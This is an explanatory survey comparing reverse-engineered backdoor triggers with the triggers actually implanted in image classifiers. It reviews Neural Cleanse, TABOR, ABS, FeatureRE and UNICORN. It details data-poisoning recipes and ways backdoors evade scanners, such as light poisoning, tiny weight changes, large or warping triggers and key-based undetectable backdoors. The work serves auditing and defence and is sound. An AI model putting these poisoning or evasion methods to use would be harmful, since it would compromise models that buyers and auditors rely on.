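# Reverse-engineered backdoor triggers versus the triggers actually implanted in training

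## What a backdoor trigger is and what it means to reconstruct one

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, an image classifier with a backdoor might label traffic signs correctly until someone sticks a small square on a stop sign, which it then labels "speed limit". In a language model, the trigger is usually a word or phrase, and the output it causes is called the payload.

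Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion or reverse engineering, uses a search algorithm to find an input pattern that makes a trained model produce the hidden behaviour, without access to the data that planted it. The reconstructed pattern often differs from the implanted trigger, which is the one the attacker used in training. Sometimes the reconstructed pattern produces the behaviour for reasons unrelated to an attack. Researchers disagree about how much this mismatch matters, partly because they have different ideas of what it would mean for the two patterns to match.

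### How poisoning implants a trigger

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied some of the images in a set of handwritten digits and added a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern to the bottom right corner of each copy. They gave the copies a false label and trained an ordinary network on the originals and copies together. With the single-pixel trigger and one false label, the network's error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On digits with the bright pixel, it failed to give the false label in at most 0.09% of cases. A buyer who tests such a model on clean images will find nothing wrong with it.

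Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, an early reconstruction method, repeated the attack with a plain white square in the bottom right corner. One of their tasks was to sort German traffic signs, in images of 32×32 pixels, into 43 classes. The attacker first picks a target label, the class into which triggered images should fall. The attacker then stamps a 4×4 white square on some of the training images and changes their labels to the target. Across the tasks that Wang and colleagues poisoned, such images made up 10% to 20% of the training data. Training then runs as normal. For each pixel, the stamping follows a simple formula:

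x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Here x is the original pixel, Δ is the colour of the pattern at that point, and m is a mask. The pattern replaces the image where m is 1, and the image stays as it was where m is 0. For the white square, m is 1 on sixteen pixels and 0 on the other 1,008.

The network learns to detect the square because doing so quickly lowers the training error. The stamped images show many kinds of signs, but they all have the same label, and the square is the one visible feature they share. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a shortcut from anywhere in the input space into the target label's region. Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in their digit classifier responded specifically to the trigger, and that three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign model fired only when the trigger was present. The backdoor's internal pathway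 is the chain from the neurons that respond to the trigger to the output they force.

An attacker can often succeed by poisoning much less of the training data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) put a small red square on 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and relabelled them. The attacker doesn't always have to change the labels, either. In another demonstration, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats and kept the label "cat", and the resulting model was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else.

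The standard measure of a trigger's strength is its attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target label (or, for a language model, the share that lead it to produce the payload). The white square on traffic signs had a success rate of 97.40%. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean signs was 96.51%, compared with 96.83% for a model without the backdoor.

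A trigger's success rate is not always zero on a clean model or close to 100% on a backdoored one. When Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) applied triggers to clean models in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, the success rate was about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance level for ten classes. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) backdoored a five-class model, but the implanted trigger worked only 72.60% of the time, which left ample room for a different pattern to do better.

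### What the auditor knows

An auditor rarely sees a trigger being implanted. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, therefore concentrated on finished models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that organisations buy models from vendors, download them from public repositories or adapt someone else's foundation model, and often have little or no view of the training data.

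The auditor has the model's weights, so they can run the model on any input and calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the output. This makes a systematic search for a trigger feasible. Wang and colleagues also assume that the auditor has correctly labelled clean inputs and enough computing power to test the model.

The auditor does not have the poisoned examples or know whether there were any. The target label is also unknown, but the auditor can try every class in turn. The form of the trigger is harder to deal with. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) draws on 20 types of backdoor attack, including colour filters, slight warping of the whole image, simulated reflections in glass and patterns that change from one image to the next. Any search for a trigger has to rely on some assumption about its form. For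 example, penalising large masks favours small patches, and that assumption fails if the attacker used a colour filter. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every backdoor defence rests on an assumption of this sort, stated or not.

Detecting that a model has a backdoor is a different problem from identifying the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) treats identifying the trigger as the hard problem. A scanner, a tool that decides whether a model is backdoored, can decide correctly and still get the trigger wrong. Reese and colleagues judge that reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds. But the programme's original goal was to identify tampered models, so this success does not show that reconstruction recovered the triggers the attackers had used.

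### Three senses in which triggers can match

Wang and colleagues compared their reconstructed triggers with the implanted ones by appearance, by attack success rate and by the neurons that each activated. Their comparison separates three things that "finding the trigger" can mean:

- **The same pattern:** the reconstructed trigger has the same pixels in the same place and the same colours, or the same words.
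- **The same effect:** it sends inputs to the same target label about as often.
- **The same internal pathway:** it produces that label by activating the machinery that the poisoning built.

A perfect match of pattern guarantees the other two, because identical inputs produce identical computations. A match of effect guarantees neither.

An invented example shows how far pattern and effect can come apart. Suppose that an attacker implants a 4×4 white square, 16 pixels in all, in the bottom right corner of 32×32 images. An auditor's search returns a 3×3 block, 9 pixels, near the same corner but shifted to the left, so that one of its three columns falls outside the square. The block and the square share 6 pixels. A common measure of overlap is intersection over union, the number of pixels that the two shapes share divided by the number that either covers:

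6 / (16 + 9 − 6) = 6 / 19 ≈ 0.32

This is a poor match on a scale where 1 means that the shapes coincide. But if the block sends 99% of images to the target label, it is an excellent reconstruction by attack success rate.

The score is low partly because the reconstructed block is smaller than the square. Even a 9-pixel block wholly inside the square would score only 9/16, or about 0.56, and a search that penalises size tends to return fewer pixels than the attacker used. The score also ignores colour, so a green block would get the same 0.32 as a white one. Overlap is a strict measure of one aspect of the first sense of matching.

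The 99% success rate could come about through two different pathways. The six shared pixels might be enough to activate the detector that the poisoning built, in which case the auditor has found the backdoor, but with a different trigger from the implanted one. Or the clean photographs of the target sign might happen to have a pale patch near that corner, and the block might resemble it. The block would then push the model toward the target class as the real patch does, and the backdoor would play no part. The auditor can't use the overlap or the success rate to tell which of these happened.

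The second possibility is plausible. Tao and colleagues studied an ordinary image classifier, trained on ImageNet photographs and available on the official PyTorch website. They found a patch that covers 0.9% of the image and makes the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. Nobody had planted a backdoor in this model, so the patch could not have relied on one.

Abad and colleagues make the same point about models that do contain a backdoor. A perturbation can cause a picture of a cat to be labelled "dog" either by activating the backdoor or by adding something the model treats as dog features. To tell the two apart, they average the network's internal activations over clean images and over images with the implanted trigger, and treat the difference between the averages as the direction in which the backdoor shifts activations. A new pattern that shifts them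 in the same direction is probably using the same pathway.

This is a sensible laboratory test, but an auditor cannot run it as it stands because the calculation needs the implanted trigger. The neuron comparison in *Neural Cleanse* needs it too. Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves can check whether a reconstructed trigger matches the implanted one in pattern and pathway, but in a real audit, the auditor can directly measure only the reconstructed trigger's effect.

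### What a search can return

A successful search may find the implanted trigger itself or a slightly trimmed version of it. Anything else that produces the behaviour is an unintended trigger, of which there are two kinds.

An alternative trigger works through the pathway that the poisoning created, even if it looks nothing like the original. Sun and colleagues built several by hand for the five-class model mentioned earlier, and the best succeeded 89.20% of the time, much more often than the implanted trigger. Abad and colleagues explain that a network compresses its input, so many different arrangements of pixels can end up in the same internal region, and there is no reason to expect only one trigger to work. Their formal definition is looser than this explanation because it requires only that the pattern usually produce the target label, which a pattern made of ordinary dog features would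 also do. The requirement that the pattern use the backdoor comes from their wording and from the way they steer the search.

A natural trigger works through a feature that the model learned from clean data, so it can exist in a model that nobody poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else, which pulls an ImageNet classifier towards the class "tennis ball". Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural Trojans" and observe that they blur the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one. An attacker can exploit either kind of model, but an auditor who wants to know whether the supplier is honest needs to tell them apart.

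Both kinds are closely related to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that make a model misclassify it. An ordinary perturbation is made for one image and generally fails on others, so a search that tests a single pattern on many images will reject it. Universal adversarial perturbations are harder to rule out because the same pattern works on many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single, barely visible patterns that changed the labels six standard networks gave to roughly 78% to 94% of validation images. They could also produce many different patterns for the same network.

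Tao and colleagues distinguish a universal perturbation in this sense from a natural trigger because the perturbation has no chosen target label. A natural trigger may also be plainly visible, as long as a person would still recognise the object. The distinction is less clear in practice. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that the misclassified images tended to fall into a few dominant classes, and a perturbation that sent most images into just one of those classes would be hard to distinguish from a natural trigger.

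Some backdoors can be triggered only by someone who holds a secret key. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes one such construction, which differs from stamping a patch on training images. It also changes the input by only about d^ε for some small ε, where d is the number of values in the input, far less than the roughly √d that a naturally occurring adversarial example needs. A backdoor planted by poisoning with a visible patch requires no secret key, which is why outsiders have a chance of reconstructing its trigger.

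These distinctions lead to three views of the mismatch. Wang and colleagues hold that reconstruction recovers the implanted trigger, at least for simple patches, closely enough to show where it sits and roughly what it looks like. Abad and colleagues think a defender doesn't need to recover the implanted trigger, because any input that activates the backdoor is enough to reveal it. Work by Tao and colleagues and by Khaddaj and colleagues supports the more sceptical view that a reconstructed trigger may be only a feature learned from clean data, so finding one does not show that anybody tampered with the model.

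## The case that reconstruction recovers the implanted trigger

The optimistic view of reconstruction rests on an argument about size, which Wang and colleagues set out in 2019. An auditor who looks for the smallest pattern that sends almost any image to the target label knows that the answer can't be larger than the implanted trigger, because the implanted trigger already works. For a label that nobody attacked, a single pattern has to overpower whatever each image really shows, and that should take many more pixels. Write δₜ for the size of the smallest pattern that moves every input to the target label t, |T| for the size of the implanted trigger, and δᵢ for the smallest pattern that does the same for any other label i. The argument is then:

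δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δᵢ

The first part follows logically for any trigger that works on every input, but the second is an expectation about how trained networks behave that experiments have to confirm.

If both parts hold, there is good reason to expect the smallest pattern to resemble the implanted trigger. A pattern that small could hardly work without the backdoor, and the backdoor responds to patterns that look like the trigger. A reconstructed trigger that looks wrong would then suggest a fault in the search, which may have stopped at a poor solution or lacked a constraint that would have excluded it. If so, reconstructed triggers should come closer to implanted ones as search methods improve.

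### The search in Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse uses the attacker's stamping formula, x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ, but keeps the trained model fixed and adjusts the mask m and the pattern Δ. Attackers had set each mask value to 0 or 1, but Neural Cleanse also allows values in between, which replace a pixel only partly. It needs these values because it searches by gradient descent, which lowers a score through many small adjustments.

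For a candidate label y, the search minimises this score over a set of clean images:

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the stamped image. The first term, ℓ, is the cross-entropy, which is close to zero when the model gives label y nearly all the probability and grows as that probability falls. The second term penalizes the pattern's size, measured by |m|, the sum of the mask values. A fully replaced pixel adds 1 to this sum and a half-replaced pixel adds 0.5, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the model still assigned label y to more than 99% of the clean images when they were stamped with the final pattern.

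The method runs one search per label. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, each search took 14.6 seconds on average and the whole scan took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Scanning more complicated models took up to 17 days. The searches find a rough solution early and spend most of their time refining it, so Wang and colleagues stopped them early and finished only those for the 100 labels with the smallest patterns, plus 100 random ones for comparison. This cut the scan of the face model to 1.3 hours.

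### Deciding whether a pattern is suspiciously small

A search returns a pattern for every label, whether or not anyone attacked that label. The auditor therefore needs a rule for deciding when one pattern is much smaller than the rest. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect.

Take an invented model with ten labels, whose searches return masks of sizes 14, 55, 57, 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 63 and 65. The median is 59.5. The distances from the median, in the same order, are 45.5, 4.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 5.5, and the median of those distances is 2.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes this figure comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. The anomaly index of the smallest pattern is its distance from the median divided by the result:

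45.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5) ≈ 12.3

Neural Cleanse flags any label with an unusually small pattern and an index above 2. The label with the 14-pixel pattern is far above that threshold, while the label with the next smallest pattern, at 55 pixels, has an index of only 1.2. An ordinary standard deviation would have worked less well here, because the 14-pixel pattern inflates it and so lies only about 2.9 standard deviations below the mean.

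The rule compares the patterns only with one another. If the smallest pattern in the example had 50 pixels instead of 14, its index would still be about 2.6 and the auditor would still flag it, though 50 is not far below 55. The rule also needs enough labels to compare. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that the rule can never flag a model with two classes, because two sizes always lie equally far from their midpoint, which makes the index 1/1.4826, or about 0.67.

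### How close the reconstructed triggers came

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They poisoned four themselves with white squares covering roughly 1% of the image. Of these four, one recognized handwritten digits, one traffic signs, and two faces (the 1,283-person YouTube model and a model of 65 public figures). The other two models, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from the inventors of the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker picks neurons inside an existing model, designs a pattern that excites them strongly, and retrains the model to connect those neurons to the target label. The triggers in these two models each covered 7% of the image.

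All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. The method identified the correct target label in each backdoored model, but it also wrongly flagged 23 labels in the YouTube model and one in Trojan Square.

The reconstructed triggers worked slightly better than the implanted ones, with success rates above 97.5% compared with above 97.0%, as expected from a search that optimises for success. Size and neuron activity are better evidence of whether the triggers match. To compare activity, Wang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons in each network's second-to-last layer whose activity changed most when a trigger was present. Those neurons were enough to keep the attack working when all the others in the layer were set to zero.

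| Model | Size of implanted trigger | Size of reconstructed trigger | Neuron activity on clean images | Activity with reconstructed trigger | Activity with implanted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.00 | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.79 | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 |
| Public figures | 576 | 171.11 | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 |
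| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 |

In the four poisoned models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same corner as the white square and looked roughly like it. Some pixels were missing, and in the colour images many of the others were not white. Wang and colleagues call the differences small, which is fair for three of the models but understates the difference for the public figures model, where the reconstructed mask was only 30% as large as the implanted one. The reconstructed triggers also produced 75% to 89% as much neuron activity as the implanted ones.

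In the two Trojan Attack models, however, the reconstructed triggers differed from the implanted ones in position and appearance, and were about one-eleventh and one-sixth the size. They produced only about half as much activity in the backdoor neurons. Wang and colleagues argue that strengthening particular neurons also affects others, which leaves the model open to a wider range of triggers, and that the search finds the smallest of them. Even in 2019, then, the evidence for a close match came from plain white squares that an attacker had planted by poisoning the training data.

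### Patching as a test of the match

A more demanding test is to repair the model with the reconstructed trigger and check whether the implanted trigger stops working. If the two relied on separate pathways, training the model to ignore one should leave the other intact. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the clean training data (all of it for the public figures, where data were scarce), stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels, and trained the model for one pass through the data. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the implanted trigger and then with clean images alone. The table shows the implanted trigger's success rate before and after each treatment.

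| Model | Before patching | After patching with reconstructed trigger | After patching with implanted trigger | After retraining on clean images alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube faces | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| Public figures | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
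| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The retraining results for the four poisoned models are strong evidence that reconstruction recovers the implanted trigger. Retraining on clean images alone barely weakened the backdoor, so the improvement came from the reconstructed trigger, and it was nearly as large as the improvement from the implanted one. The two triggers must therefore overlap heavily in their effect on the network. The Trojan Attack rows are much weaker evidence, because clean images alone removed most or all of the backdoor.

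Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the models by ranking neurons by how strongly they responded to the reconstructed trigger and switching off the highest-ranked ones. In the traffic-sign model, switching off 30% of the neurons in the layer brought both triggers' success rates close to zero and lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. In Trojan Square, the same treatment cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1% but left the implanted trigger's at 87.3%, so the two triggers evidently relied on partly different neurons.

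Patching also works only on the triggers the search finds. When Wang and colleagues planted nine white-square triggers for the same traffic-sign label, each in a different position, the first run of the method found and patched only one of them. Three rounds reduced the attack success rate of all nine to below 5%.

### Why a perfect search would still miss

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the differences they saw. The network may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, in which case a slightly different pattern activates the backdoor best. The size penalty also removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need.

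The second reason is awkward for the optimistic view because it means that even a flawless search can miss part of the implanted trigger. Suppose an attacker implants a 16-pixel square that gives the target label a probability of 0.999, and 12 of those pixels are enough for a probability of 0.995. Dropping the other four raises the cross-entropy from about 0.001 to about 0.005, an increase of 0.004, and lowers the penalty by 4λ. For any λ above 0.001, the 12-pixel version scores better, so a flawless search would return it instead of the full square.

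The inequality at the start of the argument allows this because it sets an upper bound on the recovered trigger's size, the size of the implanted trigger, but no lower bound. The score also doesn't penalise colour, so the search can use whatever colours activate the backdoor most strongly. Mismatches therefore have two possible sources. The search may fail to find the lowest-scoring pattern, which better methods can fix. Or the lowest-scoring pattern may itself differ from the implanted trigger, in which case a better search will return a pattern further from the implanted one unless the score is changed.

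### Changing the score

In *TABOR* (2019), Guo, Wang and colleagues argued that Neural Cleanse becomes useless when attackers vary the trigger's size, shape and position, because its search then finds too many patterns that fool the model for reasons other than the backdoor. Of the incorrect triggers it produced on traffic signs, some were scattered across the image, some were far too large, and some covered the sign itself. Even a correct reconstruction could include extra pixels around the implanted trigger.

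TABOR adds a penalty for each fault:

- **Size:** a stricter size penalty on the mask, which also applies to any colour outside it.
- **Scatter:** a penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours solid shapes.
- **Blocking:** a penalty if the model can no longer recognise the image after someone blanks out the area under the trigger.
- **Surplus pixels:** a penalty if the trigger, shown without the rest of the image, fails to produce the target label.

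These penalties rely on assumptions about the attacker. *TABOR* covers only triggers that are geometric shapes and common symbols in the corner of an image, on the grounds that an attacker wouldn't want the trigger to hide the object in the image.

Guo and colleagues measured how well reconstructed triggers matched implanted ones by comparing their masks. Precision is the share of the reconstructed mask that lies inside the implanted one, and recall is the share of the implanted mask that the reconstruction covers. The F1 score combines the two and equals 1 for a perfect match. For an 8×8 white square in the bottom right corner of traffic signs, Neural Cleanse scored 0.578 and TABOR scored 0.966. TABOR came closer to the implanted mask than Neural Cleanse did in 18 of 20 combinations of trigger shape, size and position on traffic signs.

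Neural Cleanse can also produce a pattern that extends well beyond the implanted trigger or misses most of it. For a 6×6 square in the same corner, the pattern covered 75% of the trigger, but more than 80% of the pattern lay outside it. On larger ImageNet photographs, the pattern never covered more than 14% of the trigger, and in three of 20 cases it missed the trigger entirely.

TABOR's success depended heavily on the trigger's shape. Its F1 scores on ImageNet average about 0.64 for plain black squares and 0.21 for the Firefox logo. It never recovered more than 27% of the logo, though most of what it returned usually lay inside the logo's outline. The models may have learned to recognise only part of the logo, or TABOR's penalties may suit solid squares better than irregular shapes. The F1 score can't distinguish between these explanations.

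Guo, Wang and colleagues revised the method in *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They dropped the penalties for scatter and blocking, and removed surplus pixels after the search instead of during it. They tested the new version on 20 backdoored models for each of five datasets. Its average F1 score was higher than Neural Cleanse's on all five, at 0.680 versus 0.584 on digits and 0.424 versus 0.110 on ImageNet, but it stayed below 0.28 on the two face datasets.

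Yet the revised TABOR identified the attacked class in all 100 models, although it also flagged a class that had not been attacked in 11 of them. Neural Cleanse identified the attacked class in 54. Much of the improvement came from TABOR's new decision rule rather than from better reconstructed triggers. The rule favours patterns that work often and remain effective when surplus pixels are removed. When Guo and colleagues applied it to the patterns that Neural Cleanse had found, the count rose from 54 to 82, so a scanner can evidently identify the attacked class even when its reconstruction is a poor match for the trigger.

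The revised paper also attributes better patching to closer trigger matches, but its averages reflect detection as well as patching. On the traffic-sign models, the attack still succeeded 75.5% of the time after patching with Neural Cleanse, compared with 1.5% for TABOR. Neural Cleanse had failed to identify the attacked class in 15 of those 20 models. If those 15 models kept their backdoors, they would account for almost all of the 75.5%.

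Combining Neural Cleanse's patterns with TABOR's decision rule gives a fairer comparison. That combination missed the backdoor in nine traffic-sign models and left an average attack success rate of 45.8%. The nine unpatched models would account for about 45 of those percentage points. In the eleven patched models, Neural Cleanse's patterns seem to have removed the backdoor about as well as TABOR's, even though they resembled the implanted trigger less closely. The same calculation for ImageNet gives a success rate of about 19% in the patched models, compared with 5.8% for TABOR, so a closer match may have helped there.

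### Guiding the search from inside the network

Another possible explanation for failed reconstructions is the search's starting point. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target label, then ran Neural Cleanse on that label from different random starting points. About 60% of runs produced something close to the rectangle, and the other 40% produced a shape that probably represents a wing. Both patterns push images towards "airplane", and nothing in the search favours the planted one if it reaches the wing first.

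This case partly supports the optimistic view. The search could find the implanted trigger in that model and usually did, so a hint about where to look might be enough. Liu and colleagues looked for that hint in individual neurons. Their method, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), raises the activity of one neuron at a time, keeps the others in its layer unchanged, and records how the outputs change. ABS treats a neuron as suspicious if it raises the score of one label for every input. It then searches for a pattern that excites that neuron, and classifies the model as backdoored if the pattern reliably makes the model assign that label to images of other classes.

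The final step matters because a healthy neuron that detects a strong feature of a class can look suspicious too. That step tests the pattern's effect but does not compare the pattern with the implanted trigger. Liu and colleagues tried ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models and reported detection rates above 90% in most settings, using only one clean image per label. They acknowledged that the method assumes, among other things, that stimulating a single neuron is enough to raise the target label's score.

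That assumption did not always hold when Qiu and colleagues reran the published code in 2022. ABS recognised their backdoored models when half the training images carried the trigger. When only 11% did, ABS missed the backdoored models, although the triggers still worked more than 99% of the time. Qiu and colleagues suggest that lighter poisoning spreads the backdoor over many neurons, so that no single neuron reveals it. They also planted backdoors while keeping every weight within 0.01 of its value in a clean model. These backdoors also worked almost every time, but ABS gave the altered models nearly the same scores as the clean ones.

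### Improving the optimiser

By 2022, Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, had traced many of Neural Cleanse's poor solutions to the stamping formula, which multiplies together the two quantities the search has to adjust, the mask and the pattern. Changing a pixel's colour alters the image only in proportion to its mask value, so when that value is near zero, the search gets almost no signal about which colour would help. Without a helpful colour, nothing pushes the mask value back up. The search gets stuck, often with many faint changes that it can't remove without weakening the pattern.

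Their method removes the mask. Each pixel gets one adjustable number for brightening and another for darkening, and the size penalty passes both through an S-shaped curve. The curve is flat at "no change" and at "maximum change", so most pixels settle at one or the other. On a clean CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse had to change 725 pixels to make the model classify 66% of planes as dogs. The new method changed 39 pixels and succeeded with 83%.

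If mismatches came mainly from flaws in the search, this improvement should have brought reconstructed triggers closer to implanted ones. Tao and colleagues show two examples from backdoored models in the TrojAI competition, where the reconstructed triggers shrank from 381 pixels to 86 and from 616 to 351. They did not measure how closely either version matched the implanted trigger. They define a good method as one whose triggers are small, succeed often, survive changes such as rotation, and take little time to compute. Their definition does not include resemblance to the implanted trigger, and it could hardly have included position, since the TrojAI attackers had placed their triggers at random locations.

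The smaller patterns improved detection modestly. Swapping the new optimiser into a leading scanner raised its accuracy on 300 competition models by 2%, from close to 90%. The results are inconclusive at best as a test of the optimistic view's prediction. The new method was much better at the task Neural Cleanse had set, but that task was to find the smallest working pattern, which may not be the implanted trigger.

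### When the implanted trigger is no longer the easiest route

The argument about size also holds only if the implanted trigger is much smaller than any pattern that would work on a label without a backdoor. Large triggers don't meet this condition. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square in the traffic-sign model beyond 14×14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, its reconstruction was no longer unusually small. They could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the YouTube face model, but only 18% in the digit model. Liu and colleagues found a much lower limit in a CIFAR-10 model, where Neural Cleanse detected every trigger up to 4% of the image and none above 6%. Triggers that are not patches cause further problems.

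The search can still work when the comparison between labels fails. When Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors for more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign labels, small patterns were no longer rare enough for the outlier test to pick them out. The searches still returned patterns that looked like the implanted triggers, so an auditor could have spotted the problem by eye.

Neural Cleanse seems to struggle with deeper networks even when the trigger is simple. Qiu and colleagues used small patches covering 3.5% of the image, which it ought to handle easily. They trained a clean and a backdoored version of each of four large networks, with 19 to 152 layers, on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Neural Cleanse told the clean version from the backdoored one in only one of the eight pairs. It flagged both versions in two pairs and neither in the other five. As the networks got deeper, the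 reconstructed trigger looked less like the implanted patch and more like the target class. Qiu and colleagues suspect that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which makes the search for the trigger harder.

One pair of models per setting is weak evidence, and the scanner that Tao and colleagues improved was correct about nine times in ten on a varied set of competition models. Qiu and colleagues themselves rated Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three defences they examined. But in their deep networks, the search drifted towards features of the target class and did not find the small implanted patch, even though the patch had success rates above 99%.

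## Reconstructing triggers that are not small patches

Neural Cleanse can only find triggers that fit its stamping formula, x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ, which computes a pixel's new value from only its old value and a fixed colour. A trigger that slightly warps the image shifts content between neighbouring pixels, so each new value also depends on the pixels nearby. No fixed mask m and pattern Δ can reproduce that on every image. The formula also can't express a trigger whose pattern changes from one image to the next. If a model was implanted with either kind of trigger, the one Neural Cleanse finds will be different, even if it works well.

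Some triggers that cover the whole image still fit the formula. For a translucent pattern blended in at 20% strength, the mask m is 0.2 at every pixel. On a 32×32 image, that mask has a size of about 205, compared with 16 for the 4×4 white square, so the size penalty pushes the search towards any smaller pattern that also works. A filter that raises contrast doesn't fit the formula, because it would need a negative m.

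A trigger search can detect a backdoor even when it cannot represent the trigger. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, trained 60 CIFAR-10 models with a warping trigger and 60 clean ones. Neural Cleanse flagged 34 of the backdoored models and none of the clean ones. The small patterns it found in those 34 models could not have been the warp, but they probably activated the backdoor, since it found nothing similar in the clean models. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 60 models trained with trigger patterns that vary by image.

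Supporters of reconstruction reply that the search should cover more kinds of trigger. Few papers report all three measurements needed to judge whether that works: how well a method separates backdoored models from clean ones, how often its reconstructed trigger succeeds, and how closely that trigger resembles the implanted one.

### FeatureRE: constraining the network's internal features

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, moved the main constraint from the image to the network's internal features. Their method, FeatureRE, splits a model at its last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image into feature values, and the second part, B, turns those values into a label. In models with six kinds of backdoor, they saw that most triggered images had similar values on the few features most involved in the backdoor, whatever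 else the image showed. Images that agree on those features lie on a flat surface in the space of all features, which they call a hyperplane.

FeatureRE searches for that surface and for an image transformation F that moves images onto it. F is a U-Net, a neural network that takes in an image and produces another, so it can warp, recolour or add a different pattern to each picture. For a candidate label y, the search minimises:

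ℓ(y, B((1 − m) · a + m · t))

Here a is the set of features of a clean image, and m now selects features instead of pixels. The values t are the averages of the selected features over the transformed images. The search has to respect three limits:

- The transformed image must stay close to the original.
- The selected features must vary little from one transformed image to another.
- The mask may cover only about 5% of the features.

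FeatureRE flags a label if the reconstructed trigger succeeds more than 80% of the time. In the published algorithm, this test writes the values t directly into the network's features. It therefore measures how well the feature pattern works, and the transformed images might do worse.

Wang, Mei and colleagues compared FeatureRE with older methods on sets of 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, one set per trigger type. FeatureRE detected 18 models with a colour-filter trigger, 18 with a warp and 19 with a pattern that varied by image. In the same order, ABS, which starts from suspicious neurons, detected 13, 11 and 3. TABOR detected 5, 3 and 3, but it also flagged 3 of the 20 clean models, so its detections are hardly informative. On plain patches, the older methods did about as well as FeatureRE, which detected all 20 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one clean model.

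The main results don't include a success rate for the transformed images or a measure of how similar they are to triggered ones, although an appendix shows pictures of reconstructed triggers. However, there is indirect evidence of a shared pathway. When Wang, Mei and colleagues reversed the sign of the selected features, the implanted triggers' average success rate fell from 96.76% to 0.26%, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

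When Xu, Liu and colleagues repeated this repair with FeatureRE's default settings, it almost completely disabled a warp trigger and a per-image pattern, but a patch trigger still worked 99.79% of the time. FeatureRE may have selected the wrong features in the patch model, or the default settings may not have suited that model. The researchers had to loosen those settings before FeatureRE could detect patch backdoors.

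### UNICORN: searching for the space in which the trigger is small

A year later, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, generalised the stamping formula itself:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t)

The function φ converts the image to another form, and φ⁻¹ converts it back into pixels. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as the old one. With other choices of φ, a small mask can describe a trigger that changes every pixel. For example, brightening a whole picture by a fixed amount changes every pixel, but it changes only one value in the picture's Fourier transform, the one that stores average brightness.

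The auditor doesn't know which φ suits the attacker's trigger, so UNICORN searches for it along with the mask and pattern. It trains one U-Net as φ and another as φ⁻¹, so that applying both in turn to a clean image nearly reproduces the image. The mask may cover at most 10% of the new space, and the triggered image must score above 0.85 on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity where identical images score 1.

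Wang, Mei and colleagues acknowledge that these limits still allow many ordinary image changes unrelated to the backdoor. UNICORN therefore adds an internal test. It combines the selected features from a triggered image with the remaining features of a different clean image, and requires the model to still give the target label. In a patch-backdoored model, the implanted trigger's features passed this test 95.32% of the time.

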